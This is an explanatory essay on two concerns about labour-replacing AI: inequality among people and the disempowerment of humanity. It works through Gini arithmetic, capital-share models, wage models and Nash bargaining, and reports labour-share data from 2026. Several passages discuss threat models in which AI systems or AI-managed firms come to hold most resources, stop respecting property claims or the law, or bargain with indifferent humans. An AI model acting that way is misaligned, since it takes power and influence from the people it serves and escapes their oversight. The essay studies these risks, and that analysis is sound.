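# Inequality Among People and the Disempowerment of Humanity as Concerns About Transformative AI

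## What are the two concerns, and can one occur without the other?

Inequality among people and human disempowerment are two concerns about what could happen if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work people are now paid to do. The concern about inequality is that the income from AI could go to the few people who own it, leaving everyone else with a small share of a very large economy. The concern about disempowerment is that humanity as a whole, however equal or unequal its members, could lose the ability to command resources and influence outcomes. This could happen if AI systems, or organisations that no person controls, come to hold most resources and make most decisions. Each can occur without the other, though public debate often conflates them.

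Both concerns assume transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a change could still leave most people in work, as the industrial revolution did. Most of the arguments depend on a stronger assumption, labour-replacing AI, which would do nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply, so that most human labour would have almost no market value. No such AI exists yet. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell works out how it would affect inequality, without predicting when it will arrive.

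Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital. Labour is people's mental and physical effort. Capital is factories, data centres, software and other things made for use in production, together with the money that can buy them. In Trammell and Patel's example of a barber shop, the chair and scissors are capital and the barber's work is labour. Workers receive the labour share of national income, and owners of capital receive the capital share, which has ranged from 20 to 40 percent in rich countries. Labour-replacing AI is a form of capital, so someone who owns enough of it can produce goods without hiring anyone.

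In discussions of disempowerment, the human share is the part of all wealth, spending or decisions that humans as a group hold or direct. Leverage is the ability to make others take account of you because you can withhold something they need or harm them. Workers who can strike have leverage over an employer, and soldiers who can refuse an order have it over a ruler.

### Measuring inequality

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all hold the same, to 1, when one person holds everything. The formula is

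G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where n is the number of people, xᵢ is what person i holds and μ is the average holding. In words: compare everyone with everyone (themselves included), take the average gap, and divide it by twice the average holding. In a small group the coefficient cannot quite reach 1. Among ten people it stops at 0.9.

For scale, Trammell and Patel report that the Gini coefficient in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They give the highest income coefficient on record for any country as 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

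A Gini coefficient gives no information about what share of the total humans hold. It is calculated only from people's holdings, so it leaves out anything that no person holds, and it stays the same if everyone's holdings shrink by the same factor.

### Four ways to divide 1,000 units

Take an economy with ten people and 1,000 units of resources, and divide the units in four ways.

| Case | What the ten people hold | Outside human hands | Gini among the people | Human share |
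|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B | One holds 991, nine hold 1 each | 0 | 0.89 | 100% |
| C | 1 each | 990 | 0 | 1% |
| D | One holds 9.1, nine hold 0.1 each | 990 | 0.81 | 1% |

In case B, 18 of the 100 comparisons show a gap of 990 and the rest show none. The average gap is 178.2, and dividing it by twice the average holding of 100 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.891. People still hold everything. In case C, people are equal but have lost nearly all of their stake, because AI systems, or organisations that no person directs, hold the other 990 units. A statistical office that published only Gini coefficients would report both A and C as perfectly equal societies. Case D combines inequality among people with the disempowerment of humanity.

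Nine of the ten people have one unit each in both B and C, so you could not tell from their household budgets which world they live in. The difference is that a human being holds the rest in B, while nobody does in C.

Current law gives AI systems no rights of their own, so case C is more likely to begin with a company or trust than with a machine that owns property in its own name. The company or trust would still have human names in its documents, but its AI managers would, in practice, be accountable to no one.

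Philosophers have drawn the same distinction without the arithmetic. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "disenfranchisement" for a condition in which humanity as a species lacks influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, whether through democratic consultation or through the whims of a single human dictator. A world under one human dictator is therefore not disenfranchised, since a human being still decides where civilisation goes. By this definition, humanity is disenfranchised in case C but not in case B. Bales also notes that a group of people might use AI to seize power and so disempower all other humans, which is an ordinary and correct use of "disempower". "Disempowerment" can thus refer to B or to C, depending on whether the speaker means most people or humanity as a whole.

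Single-number measures tend to capture only one of the two concerns or blend them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose an index of human agency that runs from 0, no meaningful influence, to 1, strong influence. They point out that the index does not specify how people divide that influence among themselves. A dictatorship and a democracy could therefore score the same. The Gini coefficient has the opposite limitation because it measures how unequally people share something, but not how much they have in total.

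Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine both concerns on purpose. They want a quantity that an AI system could aim to increase, so that it protects human power and favours the weak. They first measure each person's power in bits: someone who can attain any of k different goals for certain has log₂ k bits. They then add people up with the formula

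P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is one person's power and the positive number ξ sets how heavily the weakest count. P rises when anyone gains power, and it also rises when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. With ξ set to 1, the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the sum of 1/k over all people.

Suppose, for illustration, that each tenth of a unit lets its holder attain one more goal. P is then about 6.6 in case A, 0.15 in B, 0 in C and −3.2 in D. Cases B and C score almost the same because the formula gives the one very rich person in B almost no weight. That is reasonable when P is a target for an AI system, which should avoid both cases. P is of little use for diagnosis, however, because the score alone does not show whether a person or a machine took the 990 units.

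### How separate are they in practice?

The table shows only that each outcome is logically possible without the other. They could still occur together, or one could be too unlikely to deserve much attention. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes roughly the second view of the possibility that humanity gradually loses its influence without anyone seizing it. It argues that the most convincing arguments for this outcome either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those people intended, or end with power concentrated among humans.

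Only the second half of that objection bears on the distinction. If most stories that seem to lead to C in fact lead to B, human disempowerment is a smaller worry than it looks. But a world in which misaligned AI systems hold 990 units is still case C, and the objection there is about how the world would get to it.

Forecasts of inequality also make assumptions about the human share. Trammell and Patel argue that without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when full automation comes, or to their heirs, which is case B. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed unstated premises that this forecast needs: humans must remain the main holders of capital, they must keep control of their own investment decisions in a world where machines outthink them, and everyone, including AI systems, must keep respecting property claims of any size.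 Together, these premises keep the human share close to 100 percent. If one of them fails, the extreme inequality might remain, but among people who together hold very little, as in case D.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can have a small share of the economy and still have a lot if the economy is large enough. If the economy in case C grows a thousandfold and its division stays the same, there are 1,000,000 units, and the ten people hold 10,000 of them, or 1,000 each. Each person has ten times what they had in case A, though the human share is still 1 percent. When people hold equal amounts, each person's holding as a multiple of their holding in case A is the human share multiplied by the growth of the economy, here 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. At a human share of 1 percent, people are richer than in case A if the economy grows more than a hundredfold.

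In relative disempowerment, people lose share and influence while their living standards hold or rise. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an extreme version, in which people stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. To meet their standard, people must have lost both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. Dependence on AI is not enough, because people often hand over decisions while keeping the means to take them back. A table of holdings at one moment cannot show whether people could regain their influence.

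Absolute disempowerment means that people cannot secure even basic needs. Bales describes a similar idea, "incapacitation", which is the loss of the power to get food and shelter, form social ties and build a decent daily life. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, as in the enlarged case C, where ten people live comfortably but decide nothing important.

Inequality among people affects who goes from relative to absolute disempowerment. Suppose a person needs half a unit to live. In the original case C, everyone has 1 unit and survives. In case D, the human share is still 1 percent, but nine people have only 0.1 units each and cannot survive, while the tenth has eighteen times what a person needs. The nine would survive if growth came soon enough and they kept their share. After a thousandfold expansion, each of them would have 100 units, the same as everyone in case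 A.

This arithmetic assumes that a unit buys the same things before and after the growth. If AI-run firms bid for the same land and energy that people need for food and heating, those goods could become more expensive even as the economy expands, and 1,000 units might then buy less than 100 did before. Whether disempowerment is relative or absolute depends on what people can obtain, and total output alone does not determine that.

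### Owning, controlling and having leverage

The table counts holdings because they are easy to count, but people concerned about disempowerment care about influence, and holdings are only a proxy for it. Owning something means having a legal claim to it and its income, while controlling it means deciding what happens with it. A small shareholder in a large company already owns part of the business but decides almost nothing about it.

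AI could separate ownership from control much further. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", with human owners and AI management. It is meant to provide accountability by letting a court trace harm caused by an AI system to an identifiable person. The owner would give a master digital key to an AI manager. Whoever holds the key could spend the A-corp's assets, sign contracts and settle lawsuits in its name, and issue narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as authority to make purchases up to $100. Delaware, by contrast, requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human beings.

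If A-corps manage 990 of the 1,000 units and the ten people own them in equal parts, the result is case A in terms of ownership but close to case C in terms of who makes the decisions. The owners still have some power. As Arbel and colleagues observe, an owner who dislikes what the AI is doing could take out the assets as dividends and wind the entity down. That power helps only owners who notice that something is wrong, understand it and can still act on it.

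The proxy can also make people look weaker than they are. Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry that A-corps might come to control much of the economy by arguing that governments could tax their assets and redistribute the proceeds, and that people would still elect representatives and regulate AI. If that held in case C, the ten people with 1 unit each could vote to tax the organisations with the other 990, and a human share of 1 percent would badly understate their position. It would hold only while those organisations kept obeying the law.

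The table leaves out leverage. A government today needs people to earn the income it taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and all of them can refuse. Labour-replacing AI could do those jobs, so people could lose their leverage without losing any property. The ten people of case A could keep their 100 units each, with a Gini coefficient of 0 and a human share of 100 percent, while the officials above them no longer depended on anyone's cooperation. Bales calls illegitimate power over others "domination". In the sense he takes from earlier political philosophy, the ability to control people is enough, even if no one uses it. He applies the term to AI systems that rule people, but it fits human rulers equally well. In this version of case A, humans still decide everything, so humanity has kept its influence, but most people have lost theirs without any change in wealth inequality.

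## Why might full automation widen the gaps between people?

Rich people tend to save more of their income than poor people do, and they often earn higher returns on their savings. On its own, this would keep widening the gap between them. Trammell and Patel argue that machines' need for workers has held this process back, because as machines multiply, each machine earns less and each worker earns more. They expect full automation to remove this check. By full automation they mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Wages could still be high under that definition, so it is a looser condition than labour-replacing AI.

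### Why accumulating capital has limited itself

A worker with two hands gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two. Someone who buys an extra machine therefore raises her own income but slightly lowers the income of other machine owners. She also raises wages, because workers now have more equipment. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to a small group who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new oasis sells more water and gets richer. If they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but its price has fallen so much that together they earn less than before.

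Whether capital behaves like this depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives an example in which wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker. The elasticity is then 2. Economists often describe a whole economy with a production function that keeps this number constant, called CES for "constant elasticity of substitution":

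Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If firms pay for each input what one more unit of it adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose owners of capital start with 40 percent of all income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 40/60, or 0.667. Capital then grows a hundredfold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, the ratio falls to a hundredth of its starting value, and the capital share drops to 0.7 percent. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, the ratio rises tenfold, and the capital share reaches 87 percent. The last three columns of the table are multiples of the starting values.

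| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Total wages | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | × 1.7 | × 2.7 | × 0.03 |
| 1 | 40% | × 6.3 | × 6.3 | × 6.3 |
| 2 | 87% | × 21 | × 4.6 | × 46 |
| Infinite | 98.5% | × 41 | × 1 | × 100 |

If capital grows a hundredfold and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, capital owners' total income falls to 3 percent of what it was. If the elasticity is 2, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 13 percent, but their pay more than quadruples, a larger rise than at 0.5. Wages can therefore rise while labour's share of income shrinks.

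### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

The French economist Thomas Piketty put capital accumulation at the centre of the debate about inequality with his book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which appeared in English in 2014. Its best-known formula is r > g. When the return on capital (r) exceeds the growth rate of the economy (g), owners who reinvest most of their returns see their wealth grow faster than other people's incomes. As Trammell and Patel read him, Piketty holds that inequality therefore tends to rise from generation to generation, unless governments redistribute strongly or a shock such as a major war intervenes. For this process to raise income inequality, capital's share of income must not fall as the rich accumulate. Piketty argued that the share tends to rise, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1.

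Most economists think the elasticity has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence of low substitutability in the United States. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. If robots could do the same work as people, a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand robots would gain ten times more from making the robots 1 percent better than from improving the workers by the same amount. And if capital could have replaced labour all along, better technology should have kept raising the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace.

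The capital share also stayed roughly constant for centuries, as one would expect if capital and labour are useful mainly together. This argument has weakened, since Trammell and Patel themselves note that the share recently rose to as much as 44 percent in American nonfarm businesses. Piketty's evidence for the opposite view was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that the capital share was low then too. With an elasticity below 1, the share should have been high. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and the pattern reverses in a reanalysis that leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and prices.

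Piketty's account of history relies less on this mechanism than the criticism suggests. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, Piketty (2025) describes a long movement towards equality since about 1780. He treats r > g as a powerful opposing force that only equally powerful institutions can defeat, such as progressive taxes, universal suffrage and free education. The past is more reassuring if Piketty is right, because institutions have then already contained the force that AI would strengthen. If Trammell and Patel are right, the need for workers did much to contain it, so no institution has yet had to contain it at full strength.

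### What workers would earn

Once machines can do all the work that production needs, adding machines no longer requires adding workers. Robots therefore stay useful as their number grows, and Trammell and Patel expect robot owners' share of income to approach 100 percent. What happens to wages along the way is a separate question, and *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) has the most exact result on it. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work.

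In the model, people or computers can do each task, and a computer needs a certain amount of computing to match an hour of human work. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to do an hour of an accountant's work rents for $30. No employer will pay an accountant more than that. But an accountant who works for an hour also frees $30 worth of computing for other uses, so her work keeps its value. For a worker whose job AI also does, Restrepo's formula for the long run is

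wage = A × CEU

where CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the computing needed to replicate the worker's skill in the hardest task that she can do, and A is the extra output that one more unit of computing yields. Neither number grows with the size of the economy. Total computing does, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Their share can be no larger than the computing equivalent of all human work divided by that amount plus all machine computing. If machines supply nine times the human amount, workers get at most 10 percent of income, and at 99 times they get at most 1 percent, with the same wages in both cases.

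Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and the world's computers perform 10²¹. Existing computers therefore match only a thousand to a hundred thousand brains, so his limit is far off. He cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. At that scale, the contribution of a few billion people would be negligible.

The model also implies that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. Restrepo imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AI and carrying on as before, producing what they used to earn. In a competitive economy no such move can raise total output, so the wages they give up by leaving must be at least as large as what they would produce in the zone. However, the argument assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, whereas AI-run firms might also outbid workers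 for land and energy. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and the returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise. But people who own no land would get little benefit from higher returns on it, so the poor could still suffer large losses even under this optimistic result.

The transition would also affect workers unequally. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of computing power limits automation, wages change gradually as people move to tasks not yet automated. If the limit is instead know-how, each breakthrough can automate a task at once. Workers whose skills AI cannot yet replicate then earn large temporary premiums, while a worker whose last remaining task is automated takes a sudden pay cut.

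### From a high capital share to ever wider gaps

A high capital share produces inequality among people only if a few people own most of the capital, and ownership is already very uneven. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the American income Gini from 0.42 to roughly the current wealth Gini of 0.75, well above South Africa's record of 0.63.

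But people do not hold the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares would gain far more in value than these homes. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households held 54 percent of the public stock that households own, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, the next 40 percent held 6 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. The average household in the top group therefore has 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. These figures give a Gini coefficient of 0.90, and the true value is higher because holdings within each group are unequal too.

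Inequality could then settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95, which would hold steady if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. They expect differences in saving and returns to push it higher.

Differences in saving widen the wealth gap much more when returns are high. Suppose two people start with $1 million each and earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of her return, so her wealth grows by 18 percent a year. The other reinvests half, so his grows by 10 percent. After 50 years she has about $3.9 billion and he has about $117 million, a ratio of (1.18/1.10)⁵⁰, or about 33. If they saved the same shares of a 5 percent return, she would have only 2.6 times as much as he would. Both become very rich at the 20 percent return, so the example illustrates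 relative inequality, not poverty.

Returns differ too, because large investors can buy into young companies that the public cannot. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of technology and know-how, which outsiders find hard to assess. At present, the fortunes of new founders regularly overtake older ones. If AI systems become the entrepreneurs, the people who own those systems will own the new firms, and this source of turnover will disappear. AI might also narrow the gap in returns by helping small investors value private firms or pool their savings, though Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap entirely.

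Full automation would make inheritance more important. Today, each generation can build its own wealth by working and saving. Without substantial wages, what children have would depend on how much their parents own, how many children share it and how much the parents pass on. Families would have a strong reason to put their wealth into trusts that stop any heir from spending it, since a family that lost its fortune could not earn it back. Charitable foundations could also come to own much more. American law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned a 20 percent return and spent 5 percent would still grow by about 15 percent a year.

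The same logic applies between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because better equipment and methods could quickly make their workers more productive. If machines replace those workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000. If both earn the same return and save the same fraction of it, the first will remain 20 times richer however fast both grow. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

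Governments could prevent this by redistributing enough, which is why Trammell and Patel want a global, progressive tax on capital. They think democracies could survive full automation and vote for such a tax. The forecast also assumes that people, not AI systems, would own the capital.

### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the elasticity above 1, and the capital share with it. But he objects to inferring that the share will reach 100 percent, which he thinks can happen in only two ways. In the first, capital and labour are perfect substitutes and human work becomes worthless. Perfect substitution alone does not make human work worthless, however. Wages are unchanged in the last row of the table above, and they stay above zero in Restrepo's model. In both cases, workers' share vanishes only because capital keeps growing.

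That leaves Albrecht's second route, in which people still earn something but capital grows without limit. Investors will keep adding capital only as long as its return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it. If investors want another 3 percent for waiting, capital must return 33 percent a year before depreciation, no matter how much capital already exists.

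Keeping the return on capital above 33 percent forever is demanding. In the CES example with an elasticity of 2, the return falls as capital accumulates, though never below 40 percent of its starting level, so it would have to start above 82 percent. Trammell and Patel do expect returns many times higher than 5 percent, and better technology could raise returns as capital accumulates, a possibility the example rules out. Obsolescence also has a benefit. Last year's chip loses value because the same money now buys a better one, so each dollar saved adds more computing than before. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and Albrecht says the same about his own scenarios.

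Inequality could become extreme even if labour kept some share of income. Albrecht allows that the capital share might stop at 70 or 80 percent. Suppose it stops at 75 percent and every worker earns the same wage. The income Gini would then be 0.75 times the Gini of capital income. If people held capital as unequally as Americans hold public stock, the income Gini would be about 0.68, above the South African record. If they held it as unequally as Americans hold wealth overall, it would be 0.56, still well above today's 0.42. Albrecht's objection therefore weakens the claim that the richest would eventually own nearly everything much more than it weakens the claim that gaps would widen.

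### Work that people might keep

If people remain necessary for some important goods or services, automation could have the opposite effect. As machines make everything else cheap, people spend a growing part of their budgets on the things that still need human labour, an effect named after the economist William Baumol. Trammell and Patel accept that in that case demand for labour would soar and labour's share of income might rise.

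Therapy, nursing and live performance are common candidates for such work. For Trammell and Patel, the test is whether buyers consider the machine version close enough that they do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. A machine can meet that test without being a human performer. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI system that matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired.

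He thinks people could keep much of the work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality, crafts and entertainment. But this would not restore their share of income, because firms would have a reason to automate the work if its wage rose above the cost of the computing needed to do it. The outcome depends on how much extra people will pay for human work once they are much richer, which we cannot learn from surveys of today's buyers.

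Another reason to expect work for people is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour of legal work lost. Similarly, people could specialise in the tasks where AI's advantage is smallest. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit answers that AI can be copied. The lawyer needs an assistant because there is only one of her. If a copy of her cost $2 an hour to run and typed twice as fast as the assistant, nobody would pay him more than $1 an hour. He would still have work to do, but it might not pay a living wage.

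Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion from trade theory. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country can produce both goods and so set their relative prices. AI would be like the large country. If AI left essential work to people, output of everything else would grow while output of that work did not, until it became worthwhile to automate the essential work too. Wages in his model do not fall to zero because copies of AI systems still need chips and electricity.

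David Ricardo developed the theory of comparative advantage but did not think it protected workers from machines. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recounts that Ricardo dismissed fears about machinery before Parliament in 1819 but reversed himself two years later, concluding that machinery could lower wages even as it raised output. In June 2026, Krugman himself was somewhat less pessimistic than a few months earlier about AI's effect on workers relative to owners of capital, but more worried that AI would devalue many skills.

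### How far has this gone by late 2026?

AI is improving quickly at some kinds of paid work, though it does not yet replace labour in general. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index covers only work that people can deliver over the internet, so it does not measure progress in construction, nursing or cleaning.

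Workers in the United States received 52.7 percent of income in the business sector outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2 percent, at the end of 1960. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of all domestic income, was 49.6 percent. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

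Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. When pay grows more slowly than output per hour, the labour share of income falls, even though workers are not earning less in absolute terms.

Most of the decline in workers' share of income came before AI could have caused it, so these figures do not show that the process Trammell and Patel describe has begun. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates the sustained fall to the early 2000s and finds that the drop since the pandemic resembles earlier cycles. The consultancy economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg, for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), that the recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. Part of the fall is also an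 artefact of tax law. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the economist Jared Bernstein (econjared), cites an estimate that about a third of it reflects business owners who relabelled their earnings as profits to pay less tax.

In the jobs most exposed to AI, the technology appears to have affected hiring more than pay. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones, leaving the more exposed group 19 percent behind. The lab warns that other forces may explain part of this gap. It found little change in base pay, and the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, also found in February 2026 that wages in exposed sectors were not falling.

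Fortune (2026) reports that J. Scott Davis, who wrote the Dallas analysis, found that experience is becoming more valuable in these jobs. AI can supply the textbook knowledge that beginners offer, while it makes experienced workers more productive. For now, AI may be widening gaps between workers more than between workers and owners. But the effect on beginners is disputed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

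Owners have done much better than workers so far. According to figures quoted by econjared, real hourly wages are 3 percent above their level at the end of 2019, while real profits are 50 percent above it. About 20 Americans have fortunes equal to 12 percent of the country's annual output, up from 3 percent for the same fraction of the population in the late nineteenth century. Those estimates come from data by the economists Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez, cited in NJFAC's *Falling wages, surging wealth* (2026), and other methods give somewhat different numbers.

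It is harder to tell who will own the gains from AI. Private AI companies have fewer and richer owners than public ones, but public companies hold stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, so ordinary shareholders own a small part of them indirectly. The developers may not capture most of the profits either. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to the people who shipped goods on them, not to those who built or owned the lines. Trammell and Patel, who give this example, expect AI developers to keep more of the value they create than the average firm does. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that the people who have made fortunes from AI so far will own the automated economy.

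## Why would people lose bargaining power if their work were not needed?

People whose work is needed have leverage as well as a wage, and this leverage gives employers and governments practical reasons to treat them well. In December 2024 the essayist Rudolf Laine argued that labour-replacing AI would remove these reasons, even if a basic income kept everyone comfortable. Laine was more worried about the position of people as a group than about inequality, which many readers took to be the essay's subject.

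In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) turned the essay into a theory of how states and companies would behave. The name refers to the resource curse, in which many countries rich in oil or minerals tend to serve their citizens badly.

### Why states and companies have treated people well

According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether those organisations stay in power, through votes or threats. A government that depends on taxes from wages benefits from schools, roads, honest courts and competitive markets. Software companies that were short of programmers offered them stock options, free meals and free laundry.

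States have come to care much more about their people over the past few centuries. Drago and Laine attribute this partly to Enlightenment ideas and partly to wealth and technology, which made it affordable to help the poor. But they think most people underrate the role of incentives. Labour-replacing AI would make help even more affordable, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict, but the incentives would disappear. Most people would then depend on someone's benevolence, whereas Adam Smith observed that we do not depend on the butcher's benevolence for our dinner.

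This also affects jobs that people would prefer humans to do. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine add that states compete, so a state that taxes its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that spends the money on more AI.

The strength of that pressure would depend on how much it costs to support people relative to the size of the economy. Laine calculated that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled sixteen times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000. A state that rich could keep its people comfortable for a small share of its wealth. But it would be choosing to do so, and people would have little means of objecting if it stopped.

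### Fewer ways up for outsiders

Talent is surprisingly hard to buy. It is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it in fields they do not know, and the most able people often care more about their work than about pay. People without money can therefore gain influence, because investors need founders and a good founder can beat a much richer company.

Drago and Laine expect this to end once AI matches the most talented people. An AI that does research can be copied, so anyone who can pay for the computing can have the best one. An investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. Scientists would lose their chance of making a great discovery, and thinkers would struggle to stand out among the many ideas from AI systems. Politics might change least, because most voters probably want human politicians, and politicians make the rules.

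Outsiders matter to everyone else because people who already have power seldom want to change much. Drago and Laine fear that without outsiders, society could become static, and a person's rank would depend on what a relative did before AI arrived, such as working at OpenAI. They doubt that governments would later reduce the inequality, since one history of inequality attributes every large reduction to total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Piketty attributes much more to taxes, suffrage and education.

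AI has not closed these routes yet. Drago and Laine acknowledge that AI currently makes starting a company easier, because a small team can do more without hiring. Their prediction applies only once AI can also decide what is worth attempting.

### How the outside option sets the price

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 to the problem of how two sides divide what they can produce together. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it would have if they failed to agree. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points as large as possible. When equally strong bargainers divide a sum of money, each side gets its disagreement point plus half of what cooperation adds:

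workers' income = w + (T − w − o)/2

where T is what the two sides make together, w is what workers would have without an agreement and o is what owners would have.

Suppose workers and owners make 100 together, while owners alone would make 20 and workers alone 10. Cooperation adds 70, and if they split that gain equally, workers get 10 + 35 = 45. Now suppose better machines let owners make 88 alone. Cooperation then adds only 2, and workers get 11. The total is still 100, and workers could still make 10 by themselves, but they lose 34 because owners can now make more without them.

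| Situation | Owners without a deal | Workers without a deal | Owners get | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners need workers | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Owners hardly need workers | 88 | 10 | 89 | 11 |
| Owners hardly need workers, and failure costs workers 6 | 88 | 4 | 92 | 8 |
| The same, but workers can do 30 of damage | 58 | 4 | 77 | 23 |

In the third row, if owners and workers cannot reach a deal, the owners buy up land and energy that the workers rely on, which leaves the workers with 4. The workers would therefore accept a deal that gives them 8, and both sides gain compared with failing to agree. But the workers had 10 when they had no dealings with owners, so a peaceful, voluntary agreement can still leave one side worse off than if the two had never met.

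The same formula applies when citizens bargain with a state, or humanity with AI systems. The drop from 45 to 11 moves income and power from some people to others if the other side is an employer or a government run by people, but it lowers the human share if the other side is a population of AI systems. Neither case requires formal negotiation. For example, a government that softens a budget because it fears a general strike is already responding to its disagreement point.

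### A model of people and AI

Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, so that the relationship stays good for both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses Nash's framework to test this hope. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species. Mohseni counts a relationship as mutualism only if people are better off than they were before AI, which is a stricter test than whether they are better off than they would be without a deal.

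In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. If people get the share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive AI has made the resources people hold. Before AI, people had the whole unit and s was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to do as well as before, because sx is still 5 × 0.2 = 1.

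The share of resources people can get depends on θ, the fraction of its productivity that AI would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI that does not care about people will give them at most 1 − θ of the resources, because their cooperation is worth no more than that to it. When θ is 0.5, it can give them the fifth they need and still gain from their cooperation. When θ is 0.9, it will give them at most a tenth, and their payoff falls to 0.39. For a given θ, the AI's capability makes no difference.

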